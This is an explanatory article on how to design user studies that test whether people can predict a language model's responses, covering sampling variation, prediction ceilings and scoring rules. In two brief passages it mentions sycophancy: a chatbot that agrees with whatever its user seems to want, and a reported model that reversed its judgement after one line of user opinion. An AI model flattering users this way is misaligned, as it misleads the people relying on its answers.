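# Measuring whether people can predict a language model's responses: the design of user studies

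## What it means to predict a language model's response

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Response prediction studies measure how well people can predict what such a program will write. A researcher shows a participant a question or an instruction, asks what a particular model will answer, and compares the prediction with the model's actual output. The method comes from interpretability, the part of machine learning concerned with making models understandable to people. Interpretability researchers have for years tested explanations by whether they help someone predict a model's output. Much of that earlier work dealt with models that pick one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Chatbots write whole paragraphs, which causes much of the difficulty in designing these studies.

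### One trial from start to finish

The trial described here is an invented example. A participant sits at a screen and reads a message of the kind people send to chatbots:

> My friend still owes me 200 dollars and asks for 100 more. Should I lend it?

Below the message, the participant sees the name of a model and the question "What will this model answer?" She types "No, because the first 200 dollars are still unpaid" and presses a button that locks her prediction. The model's response appears only after that: "I would hold off. Your friend has not repaid the first 200 dollars, and a second loan could strain the friendship."

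A scorer compares the participant's statement with the model's response, using a rule that the researcher wrote beforehand. Suppose the rule gives 0.5 for the right advice and divides the other 0.5 equally among the reasons in the response. The participant got the advice right and named one of the two reasons, so she scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Her locked statement is the response prediction, and the model output it is scored against is the reference response.

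Her sentence could just as well be her own advice about the loan, so the researcher can't tell from it whether she was thinking about the model or about the friend. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, dealt with this by presenting the language model as a "robot" and explicitly telling participants to predict the robot's answer, whatever they themselves believed to be correct. That instruction is sensible, but a person whose own opinion happens to match the model's will still score well, whether or not she knows anything about the model.

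Real studies have used trials like this one. For example, in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), people predicted both a model's verdict on a moral question and the reason it would give.

### Prompts, sampling and notation

The prompt is all the text that a language model receives. In a chat product, it usually includes a system prompt, which the user never sees. This is a set of standing instructions that the product's developer places before the user's message, for example about tone or topics to avoid. A system prompt that demands a one-word answer would completely change the response to the loan question, even though the user's words stay the same. A study that doesn't specify the system prompt therefore hasn't fully specified what its participants are predicting.

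A language model writes its response in pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next piece, and the software usually samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a different response each time someone submits it.

Four symbols cover all of this:

- *x* is the full prompt, system prompt included.
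- *y* is a response, drawn from *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability distribution over possible responses to that prompt.
- *ŷ* (read "y-hat") is the participant's prediction.
- *s*(*ŷ*, *y*) is the similarity score, a number for how close the prediction came to the response.

A researcher might sample 100 responses to the loan question and sort them by their advice. In this invented example, 60 responses advise against lending, 25 advise lending on written terms, and 15 lay out considerations without recommending anything. The estimated probability that a response advises against the loan is then 60/100 = 0.60. The participant's "no" would have matched only those 60 responses, so her 0.75 depends partly on which response the researcher happened to draw.

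### Simulatability

The idea that a person who understands a model should be able to predict it is older than today's chatbots. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field judged interpretability largely by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed tests to replace it. The most demanding tests have real users do real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. The least demanding use no people and rely on some formal property of the model. Tests in the middle have lay people do simplified tasks, and two of the tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim list for these tests concern prediction.

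In forward simulation, as they describe it, a person receives an explanation and an input and must state the model's output, "regardless of the true output". For example, if a classifier wrongly labels a positive film review as negative, the correct prediction is "negative". In their counterfactual simulation, the person receives an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output. They allow for "related variants" of this task, one of which has since become the usual form.

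That variant comes from Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They show people an input that the researchers have already edited and ask what the model will do with it. Their reason is that this is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits. Later work also uses their definition of a simulatable model as one whose behaviour on new inputs a person can predict. People can be better or worse at this, so simulatability is best treated as a matter of degree. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees the model's output for the original input and predicts its output for a changed version.

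The loan trial is a forward simulation without an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim included explanations because they wanted to evaluate them, but the task makes sense without them. Explanations can even make the task too easy, because many of them directly reveal the output for the input they explain, as Hase and Bansal point out. To turn the trial into a counterfactual simulation, the researcher would show the participant the model's response, then give her an altered prompt and ask her to predict the new response: "My friend has repaid every earlier loan and asks for 100 dollars. Should I lend it?" In Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 version, the participant would instead have to say how to change the prompt so that the model recommends lending.

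These tasks draw on different knowledge. A forward prediction rests on whatever the participant already believes about the model. A counterfactual prediction gives her one observed response to work from, and the hard part is judging whether the change in the prompt will affect the response. She can avoid that judgment by repeating the response she has just seen. Hong and Roth describe this anchoring as a common failure of language models that take the participant's role, and a study with human participants would do well to check for it too.

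### From labels to open-ended text

For a model that answers yes or no, the score *s*(*ŷ*, *y*) is 1 if the prediction equals the output and 0 if it doesn't. This rule is useless for free text, because practically nobody will reproduce a response word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point with news summaries. Someone who knows that a model includes the key event in its summaries can infer that a summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony. They can't infer the exact wording, but their knowledge of the model narrows down the possible outputs.

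Limpijankit and colleagues treat a person's expectation as the set *h*(*x′*) of responses that the person considers possible for a new prompt *x′*. The expectation holds if the actual response is in the set. Because no one can write out such a set in full, the researchers approximate it. They break a model's explanation of its behaviour into small units of content and measure the share of those units that appears in the model's output for a new input. In their human evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo, the average share was 0.81 or 0.89 for news summaries, depending on the type of explanation, and 0.51 or 0.59 for medical suggestions.

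Those figures are informative about the explanations, but they do not measure response prediction in the sense of the loan trial. The annotators could see the model's output when they made their judgements, and they did not have to guess it beforehand. The figures therefore estimate what a careful reader could have inferred from the explanation. They do not measure what readers would actually have predicted, and people may well infer less from an explanation than it contains.

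A prediction can be right because it is vague, a problem that labels mostly hide but that is easier to see when a prediction is treated as a set of responses. "The response will mention money" would presumably hold for all 100 of the invented responses to the loan question, and it shows no knowledge of the model. "It will either advise against the loan or insist on written terms" holds for 85 of them, and "it will advise against the loan" for 60. A prediction that adds the two reasons is the most specific and holds for fewer still. Anyone scoring written predictions has to decide how much credit to give a more specific prediction for its greater risk of being wrong.

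Researchers also have to decide which features of a response participants need to predict. A participant may correctly predict the model's advice without expecting it to come as six paragraphs with headings. Whether the prediction failed depends on what the researchers wanted to know.

### Ratings, trust and confidence

Researchers often collect other judgements that look like evidence of predictability. The most common is a rating given after the response has appeared. If the participant in the loan trial rated the advice six out of seven, her rating would show that she approved of it but not whether she had expected it, since she might have approved of the opposite advice too.

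Ratings may not even track the quality of what people have just read. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) claims that user evaluations of language models reflect expectations more than performance. Its questionnaire had matching items for people to answer before and after they used a chatbot, such as whether they expected it to help them finish tasks more quickly and, later, whether it had. Such an expectation comes before the response, as a prediction does, but it can't be checked against a particular response. Someone can expect a chatbot to be useful without knowing what it will answer about the loan.

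People's ratings of explanations are also a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict a model's responses. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) had people use a model's explanations to guess its outputs on changed inputs, and found that their success did not correlate with how plausible the explanations were. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predicted who would simulate the model correctly, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest link.

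Trust is harder to separate from prediction because the two are related. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, start from the premise that users trust algorithms more when they can predict what the algorithms do. Even so, each can occur without the other. Doshi-Velez and Kim give aircraft collision avoidance as an example of a trusted system, but few passengers could predict its output in a given situation. Someone who has learned that a certain chatbot agrees with whatever its user seems to want can predict it very well and has good reason not to trust it. A trust questionnaire therefore can't show whether people can predict a model's responses, only how willing they say they are to rely on it.

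Studies can also measure whether participants feel able to predict the model. Hong and Roth asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were about the robot's answer, and recorded the guess itself as a separate item. This is the right design because it lets researchers compare the two. If the loan participant is certain of her "no" and the reference response recommends lending on written terms, she misunderstands the model and doesn't know it. That is arguably worse for her than having no idea what it would say, since a person who knows she can't predict the model will at least check what it wrote. If researchers recorded only confidence, they would count her among the people who understand the model best.

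### Why researchers want the measurement

One practical reason is that people have to decide whether to use a model, and for what, before they see its response to the case at hand. Popowski and colleagues argue that people need to predict how algorithms will behave to choose effectively whether and how to interact with them. Limpijankit and colleagues add that in medicine, failing to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs can put its users at serious risk.

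This measurement was originally used to test explanations, and it still is. Hong and Roth use it to test whether the explanations that language models write about their own answers help people predict the next answer. Earlier research had cast doubt on whether these explanations reflect how the model reached its answer. Because tests with people are slow and expensive, some researchers now use a second language model instead of human participants. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs that these models mostly solve the task themselves and that the explanations change their predictions only a little. If this holds more widely, human participants will be hard to replace.

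A newer use of prediction is to test whether published rules of behaviour help people anticipate a model's responses. Several developers publish such rules, often called a model spec, and Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* argues that whatever helps users and developers predict a model is a good candidate for inclusion. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says its spec includes default behaviours partly "so people can anticipate what happens", but acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the document. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found contradictions and ambiguities within existing specs, which would make responses hard to predict even if models followed the specs as closely as possible. Someone could therefore study the rules closely and still be wrong about the loan question.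 To test whether the rules help, a researcher can have only some participants read them, then compare how well the two groups predict the same responses.

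## Choosing and fixing the responses to be predicted

To compare two groups on the same responses, a researcher needs a fixed set of responses, because a language model can respond differently each time it is given the same question. For example, if a researcher submits the loan question 20 times to one version of one model, 14 responses might advise against the loan, 4 might advise lending on conditions and 2 might take no side. Each of the 20 is a response from the model, so the researcher has to decide which of them to score predictions against.

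### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Much of the variation comes from random sampling, which many services let users adjust through a setting called temperature. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula for the probability of the next piece *i* at temperature *T*, where *z*ᵢ is the number that the model computes for that piece and the sum runs over all possible pieces *j*:

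*P*(*i*, *T*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Lower temperatures favour pieces of text that were already likely. Suppose "No" has probability 0.7 and "Yes" 0.3 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so "No" rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely piece, so the response should be the same every time.

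Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a Qwen model was sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differ because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding errors. Those small changes can alter which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the rest of the text follows from that word.

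When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that can also produce identical responses above temperature 0, using a fixed random seed for each request, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Both methods require control of the server. Researchers studying a commercial chatbot don't have that control, and they may not even be able to set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set it.

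How much variation between runs matters depends on what participants have to predict. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) divided the number of distinct responses by the number of runs. For GPT-4o mini, the result was 0.24 at temperature 0 and 0.99 at temperature 0.7, so nearly every run at the higher setting produced a new text. But this measure counts any change of wording, even when the content is much the same, as it presumably is in the 80 biographies of Feynman.

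Verdicts vary less than wording across runs. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), the closest published match to the loan question, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs at temperature 0.4 for 96.1% of the conflicts, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 86.6%. The gap between models can be much larger. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), where models judged attempts at persuasion, GPT-5.5 gave the same judgement in all three runs for 89.8% of items and MiniMax-M2.5 for 58.5%.

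The reasons in a response are probably less stable than its advice. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) had a DeepSeek model answer the same questions about one scientific paper eight times. The average similarity between answers, where 1 is the closest match, was 0.921 for factual questions and 0.551 for questions that asked for a justification. Good answers can also contradict each other. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), two runs of Claude 4.7 on whether HTTPS makes a website safe both scored 9 or above for quality, but one listed two guarantees that HTTPS provides and the other stated that there is only one.

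Some variation in responses comes from details the question leaves out. Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, sampled 25 answers from GPT-3.5 on how much cargo an SUV holds, without saying whether the rear seats were up or down. With ambiguous prompts like this one, the answers tended to cluster around more than one value. The loan question also leaves out many details, such as why the friend needs the money. A researcher can add such details to make the responses more uniform, but doing so changes the prompt being studied.

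### Instructions, earlier messages and silent updates

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also moved their instructions, unchanged, from the user's message to the system prompt. This changed 22.5% of verdicts, compared with 8.3% when they ran the same prompt again. Removing the instructions and letting the models write freely changed 55% of verdicts, as judged by an automatic classifier. The models blamed the person telling the story in 38.2% of cases when they had to pick a verdict, and in 9.2% when they wrote freely. These figures suggest that a forced one-word verdict, though easy to score, will often differ from what the model would tell someone in an ordinary chat.

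Earlier messages can change a model's answer even when that answer looks settled. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable in all 21 draws for someone in a story to clean an open wound by pouring water on it, then switched to "wrong" after the user added one fairly confident line of opinion. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant text can also flip individual answers, and that average accuracy hides these flips. Each reference response should therefore come from a fresh conversation, with any memory feature turned off.

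The provider can also change the model during a study. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (the addresses through which programs reach a model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI. They had no way to confirm these changes, and the providers that replied wouldn't give details.

The best protection against a change of model is to request a dated snapshot, which names one fixed version, rather than an alias such as "gpt-5", which can point to a newer version at any time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that all nine providers they examined offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented a snapshot that users can pin, and only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. They also warn that setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the seed does not help if the provider replaces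 the model behind the name.

Chat websites are even harder to hold fixed. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tracked the scores that Grok 4 gave to a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the website, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025 and from 70 to 75 two weeks later, with no documented change of version. Through the API, the interface for programmers, the average was 24.8 both times. A participant who knows Grok from the website could correctly predict its answer there and still be marked wrong if the researcher collected the reference response through the API. A study of what ordinary users know should collect its reference responses from the product they use, even though it is less stable.

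*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much they differ by chance. A researcher can adapt it to check for updates by collecting two batches of responses on the first day of the study and a third on the last, then testing whether the third differs from the first by more than the second does. Without the second batch, she could easily mistake chance variation for an update. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that when identical prompts were repeated after days or weeks, one Claude model gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, and a model the paper calls Luna did so 85.6% of the time. Luna may not have changed at all, since its answers varied a lot from run to run anyway.

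### One recorded response, live responses or a set

The simplest design records one response per prompt beforehand and scores everyone against it. All participants then face the same task, and the researcher can check in advance that no response is cut off. The drawback is that scores depend on which response happened to be recorded. For the loan question, 6 of the 20 possible reference responses would make "no" wrong for every participant. If a study had 20 prompts like this one and its participants always named the most common answer, their average score would have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/20) ≈ 0.10, purely because of which responses were recorded. Adding prompts would reduce this error, but recruiting more people wouldn't, because they would all face the same 20 responses.

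If the model instead answers live for each participant, the luck averages out across people. With 50 participants, the standard deviation falls to √(0.21/1000) ≈ 0.014. Live responses are also the most realistic, since this is how people use chatbots. But they are less fair to individuals, because two people can make the same prediction and score 1 and 0, which is hard to defend if the score determines their pay. The model may also be updated during the study. If one group mostly takes part in the first week and the other in the second, a change to the model will look like a difference between the groups.

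Scoring each prediction against all 20 recorded samples removes most of this luck. A prediction of "No" always scores 14/20 = 0.70, "lend on conditions" scores 0.20, and "it won't take a side" scores 0.10. This is the best default for a study whose main purpose is measurement. It takes more work, because each written prediction must be compared with all 20 samples, or at least with each kind of response. It also changes what participants have to predict, since "What will this model answer?" suggests that there is only one answer.

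Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 participants ten GPT-4 responses to one question and told them to imagine having asked it on ten separate occasions. Researchers could use the same wording in a prediction study and ask which answer would come up most often. They should probably not show the whole set until participants have made their last prediction, because seeing it affects what people believe about the model. Some of Swoopes and colleagues' participants took agreement among the ten responses as a sign of reliability, and one took differences among them as a sign of knowledge, although the trust questionnaires showed no statistically significant effect. If participants need feedback after each trial, researchers can show them one randomly chosen response and still score them against the full set.

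### The prediction ceiling

Because the responses vary, even someone who knew the model perfectly would sometimes be wrong. The prediction ceiling for a prompt *x* is the highest expected score that any prediction can reach:

*C*(*x*) = max over *ŷ* of E[*s*(*ŷ*, *y*)], with *y* drawn from *p*(*y*|*x*)

Here E is the average over fresh draws of the response. Let *s* be 1 when the prediction names the right kind of advice and 0 otherwise. A prediction's expected score is the share of responses that give the predicted kind of advice, so the best prediction is the most common kind. For the invented loan batch, the estimated ceiling is 14/20 = 0.70.

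We can also calculate how often the model agrees with itself. If we draw two different samples from the 20, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, and the two samples give the same advice in 14 × 13 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 196 of them, or about 52%. This is lower than 70% because both answers now vary. It is roughly the score of a participant who runs the model once and copies the result as their prediction. That participant says "no" only 70% of the time, and their other guesses are rarely right. Someone who always says "no" scores 70%, so the ceiling is 0.70. If a researcher used 0.52 by mistake, participants could score above the supposed maximum.

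Published consistency figures are not directly comparable, because papers define consistency differently. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines it as the share of runs that give the most common answer, which is the quantity needed for the ceiling. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report how often three runs all agree. In the loan batch, the most common answer accounts for 70% of the 20 responses, but two distinct responses agree only 52% of the time and three agree only 32% of the time (2,208 of 6,840 ordered triples). These measures are closer together when a model is very consistent. For GPT-5.5, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* reports agreement of at least 92.8% between pairs of runs and 89.8% across all three.

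Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they predict noisy brain recordings, and they call the limit a noise ceiling. One common method, described in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), splits repeated recordings into two halves and correlates their averages. This correlation measures reliability, but both halves are noisy. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) takes the square root of the reliability to get the highest possible correlation between a noiseless predictor and the noisy data. A reliability of 0.49, for example, would give a ceiling of 0.70. A prediction study would need the square root if participants predicted numbers, such as a model's rating of each of 50 essays, and the researcher scored the predictions by correlation.

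The ceiling also depends on how the researcher sorts the responses. If she only wants to know whether the model recommends caution, she might merge "no" with "lend on conditions", which raises the ceiling to 18/20 = 0.90. If participants also have to name the reasons, the ceiling will fall. A ceiling is therefore specific to a prompt, a model and a scoring rule. It is also an average over possible draws. Once the researcher has fixed a single response as the reference, "no" scores either 1 or 0 on that prompt, so 0.70 is meaningful only across many prompts or many draws.

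### Normalised scores

A raw score of 0.55 looks mediocre if the maximum is 1 and rather good if it is 0.70. Brain researchers sometimes report results as a percentage of the noise ceiling, as in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025). For predictions, it makes sense to subtract the chance score as well:

normalised score = (observed − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

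Suppose participants choose among the three kinds of advice and average 0.55 on the loan question. Random choice would average 1/3, and the best possible score is 0.70. The normalised score is (0.55 − 0.333)/(0.70 − 0.333) = 0.217/0.367 ≈ 0.59, so participants got about 59% of the way from chance to the best possible score.

This number becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to chance. If the 20 responses had split 8, 6 and 6, the ceiling would be 0.40 and the denominator only 0.067. An observed score of 0.38 would then give 0.70, and an observed score of 0.42 would give 1.30. With 100 participants and a live response for each, a difference of four percentage points could easily be luck. A few prompts like this can dominate the result of a study with many prompts, so it is safer to average the observed scores, chance scores and ceilings across prompts first, then divide once.

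Taking too few samples causes a different problem, because the most common answer in a small batch tends to look more common than it is. *Do LLMs Have Values?* uses five runs per question. Suppose a model picks among three answers at random, so that the true ceiling is 1/3. In five runs, the most common answer will account for 56% of the responses on average. The researcher would then set the ceiling far too high and make her participants look worse than they were. One remedy is to find the most common answer in one half of the samples and count how often it appears in the other half.

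Even 20 samples leave a lot of uncertainty. In the 100 invented responses to the loan question, the share of "no" was 0.60. If that is the true share, about one in four batches of 20 will contain 14 or more "no" responses. With a ceiling of 0.60, the same participants would have a normalised score of 0.81 instead of 0.59. Studies should therefore always report the raw score, the chance level and the ceiling beside the normalised score.

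### How the choice of reference can raise scores

A researcher who needs one reference response may well pick a "typical" one, and the obvious choice is the most common kind. Suppose the model says "no" 70% of the time, says "lend on conditions" 20% of the time and won't take a side 10% of the time, and that 72%, 18% and 10% of participants predict these responses, respectively. Against a randomly drawn reference, the participants' expected score is 0.72 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.55. Using a typical "no" response as the reference raises their score to 0.72, even though they know no more about the model.

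Using the model's most common answer as the reference can be legitimate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva do this when they measure how often rewriting a dilemma changes the verdict. They use the majority verdict from three runs and leave out cases where all three differ. In a prediction study, this reference tests whether people know the model's usual answer, and the ceiling becomes 1 because the usual answer is always correct. Keeping the old ceiling of 0.70 with this reference would be a mistake, because the normalised score would be (0.72 − 0.333)/0.367 ≈ 1.05, which is above the maximum of 1.

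Choosing a response by eye is worse, because no one can say afterwards what the ceiling was. A researcher who reads through 20 responses will probably prefer a clear and sensible one, which is also what participants would guess if they knew nothing about the model. Discarding responses has a similar effect. If she drops the two that take no side because they seem unhelpful, the share of "no" rises from 14/20 = 0.70 to 14/18 ≈ 0.78. Nicholson excluded refusals when measuring how much outputs vary, but a prediction study should keep them, because knowing that a model will refuse is part of knowing how it behaves. The reference should be drawn at random before anyone reads the responses, with rules for technical failures written down in advance.

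### What to record and publish

*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave in long coding sessions, is a good example to copy. It lists the exact API name of each commercial model, the provider and the dates of collection, and warns that names ending in "latest" can change without notice. A prediction study should publish the following:

- the exact model name, whether it is an alias or a snapshot, the provider, the interface (website or API) and the time of each response;
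- the full text sent to the model, including the system prompt and any earlier messages, or a statement that the researchers could not see the system prompt;
- the temperature, length limit and seed where these exist, and the reasoning setting, which Kaplan found could hide a change in a model's behaviour;
- for a model run on the researchers' own machines, the software and hardware, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that even the number of graphics processors can alter responses;
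- every response collected, including refusals and discarded ones, with the rule that selected the references;
- the number of responses of each kind, the ceiling calculated from them, and the comparison between the first and last day.

Some providers' terms may not allow researchers to republish raw responses. *ContextEcho* plans to release its scripts in such cases, so that others can generate responses themselves. This is less useful for a prediction study, because the new responses may differ from the ones participants predicted and so can't be used to check the original scores. Researchers who can't republish the raw responses should at least publish the category of each one, which is enough to recompute the ceiling.

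## Ways of asking for a prediction

After settling on the reference responses, a researcher has to decide how participants will give their predictions. In the loan trial, the participant typed a sentence. She could instead have clicked "advises against the loan", given that answer a 70% probability, ticked the reasons she expected the model to give, or picked the model's response out of four candidates. In all of these formats, participants predict the content of one response, rather than whether the model will be right or what sort of character it has. But the formats require different amounts of knowledge, so the same person can look well informed in one and ignorant in another.

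### Choosing among options

Multiple choice is the easiest format to run. For the loan question, the options might be "advises against lending", "recommends lending on conditions" and "takes no side". A participant can answer in a few seconds and nobody has to interpret the answer, so a study can cover many prompts.

Hong and Roth used yes/no questions, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. In their counterfactual simulation, the 28 participants were right 61.4% of the time without explanations, but accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers had altered the question. It was 82% when they had swapped a word like "all" for "some", but only 36% when they had changed an assumption in the original question, for example by replacing the king of France with a president. Because the chance level is known, it is easy to see that 36% is worse than guessing, and that participants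 seem to have had a wrong idea of the model on these questions.

The main drawback is that the options give participants information. A participant who would never have thought that a chatbot might refuse to take sides learns from the list that it might. The list also has to cover what the model does, so it's safest to build it from sampled responses and add "something else". Meaningful option names make it easier to predict correctly without knowing the model. When Poché and colleagues put language models in the participant's role, the models scored above 0.7 on several datasets after seeing only the task and the names of the options.

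A click also doesn't show why someone chose an option, so Hong and Roth asked for a short written justification of each guess. Some participants wrote that they expected the model to stick to its earlier answer. Others relied on a detail in the model's explanation that sounded convincing but didn't determine its next answer. These comments help separate understanding from luck, but they describe the participant's reasoning and are not predictions of the model's reasoning.

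A click also doesn't show how sure the participant was. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That looks like overconfidence, but we can't say how much, because a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a specific probability of being right.

### From guesses to bets

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text one letter at a time, trying each letter until they got it right, and counted the guesses. The count is informative because someone who needed two guesses was closer than someone who needed ten.

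The same game works for the loan question, where a participant whose "no" is wrong guesses again. Suppose that over many invented prompts, each with three possible kinds of answer, participants are right on the first guess 70% of the time, on the second 20% and on the third 10%. People who knew the model perfectly would produce these counts under at least two patterns of responses. In the first, responses to every prompt split 70, 20 and 10, as in the loan question. In the second, the model gives one fixed answer to half of the prompts, splits evenly between two answers on a fifth of them, and splits evenly among three on the rest. The average uncertainty about the model's answer is about 1.16 bits per prompt in the first case and 0.68 in the second, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

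Guess counts therefore give only a range for the entropy of a text. Shannon's range for printed English was 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, according to Teahan and Cleary (1996) in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, pointed out that neither end of such a range converges to the true value, except in special cases, however much text people guess. They instead had people bet on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1, since the text used 26 letters and the space. On the text that Shannon had used, this gave an upper limit of 1.25 bits per character.

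In a betting version of the loan trial with odds of 3 for 1, a participant might put 70 of her 100 chips on "no", 20 on "lend on conditions" and 10 on "no side". She would end up with 210, 60 or 30 chips. If she put all 100 on "no", she would have either 300 or nothing, and someone who carries her chips from prompt to prompt and always bets everything will soon have none left. In the long run, her chips grow fastest if she divides them according to her real probabilities, so her bets reveal what she believes.

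### Spreading probability over the options

Instead of gambling, participants can express the same beliefs by dividing 100 points among the options. This takes longer than clicking on one option, and it's harder for people who aren't used to thinking in probabilities. But it lets the researcher distinguish a participant who is nearly certain of "no" from one who only slightly favours it. It doesn't show what reasons participants expect the model to give.

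It is difficult to score these reports in a way that gives people no reason to distort them. The obvious rule, which scores participants by the probability they assigned to the model's actual answer, gives anyone who understands it a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a participant believes that the three kinds of answer have probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with "no" the most likely. If she reports this honestly, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of "no", it is 0.70.

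A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting your true belief gives the best expected score. The best known is the Brier score, which is a loss, so lower is better:

loss = Σⱼ (*r*ⱼ − *o*ⱼ)²

Here *r*ⱼ is the probability reported for option *j*, and *o*ⱼ is 1 for the option that occurs and 0 for the others. The loss runs from 0, for certainty in the right option, to 2, for certainty in a wrong one. For the same participant, the two reports compare as follows:

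| Model's answer | Her belief | Loss if she reports (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Loss if she reports (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against lending | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Lend on conditions | 0.2 | 1.14 | 2 |
| Takes no side | 0.1 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Expected loss | | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Certainty is the better report when the model says "no", but it costs so much otherwise that honesty wins on average. This holds for any belief *p*, because the expected loss can be rewritten as:

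expected loss = Σⱼ (*r*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)² + 1 − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ²

The participant controls only the first term, which is the squared distance between her report and her belief. It is 0 if she is honest and 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14 if she claims certainty, which is the difference between 0.46 and 0.60. The remaining terms come from the uncertainty. If the model's responses actually split 70, 20 and 10, then 0.46 is also the lowest average loss anyone can achieve on this prompt, and so is the equivalent of the prediction ceiling for single guesses.

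### Paying for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if participants care about their expected score. Many people prefer a safe payment to a risky one with a slightly higher average. If the researcher converts Brier losses directly into money, these people will report probabilities closer to an even split than they actually believe, because that makes their payment vary less.

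Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed paying participants by lottery. The computer draws a random number, and the participant wins a fixed prize if her loss is below it. For the loan question, the number could be anything from 0 to 2 with equal probability. A participant who reports honestly would win 1 − 0.46/2 = 77% of the time, and one who claims certainty would win 70% of the time. Since there is only one prize, a participant who wants the best chance of winning it should report honestly, whatever her attitude to risk.

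In practice, participants often don't report what they believe. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students in Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to state that chance. Someone who hears 80% should report 80%, so false reports were easy to spot. When participants could see how each possible report would affect their chances of winning 8 dollars, many gave false reports, and these tended towards 50%. In an earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), over 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

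Results from other groups in the experiment suggest that seeing figures about the incentives caused the false reports. Participants who saw no such figures made far fewer false reports and showed no systematic bias. Another group saw their chances of winning only in the feedback after each round. Their reports were equally good at first but got worse as they learned more. Giving participants a calculator for the overall chance of winning removed the pull towards 50%, but the rate of false reports stayed high. When Danz and colleagues offered the lotteries without asking about beliefs, most participants still failed to choose the one with the best overall chance.

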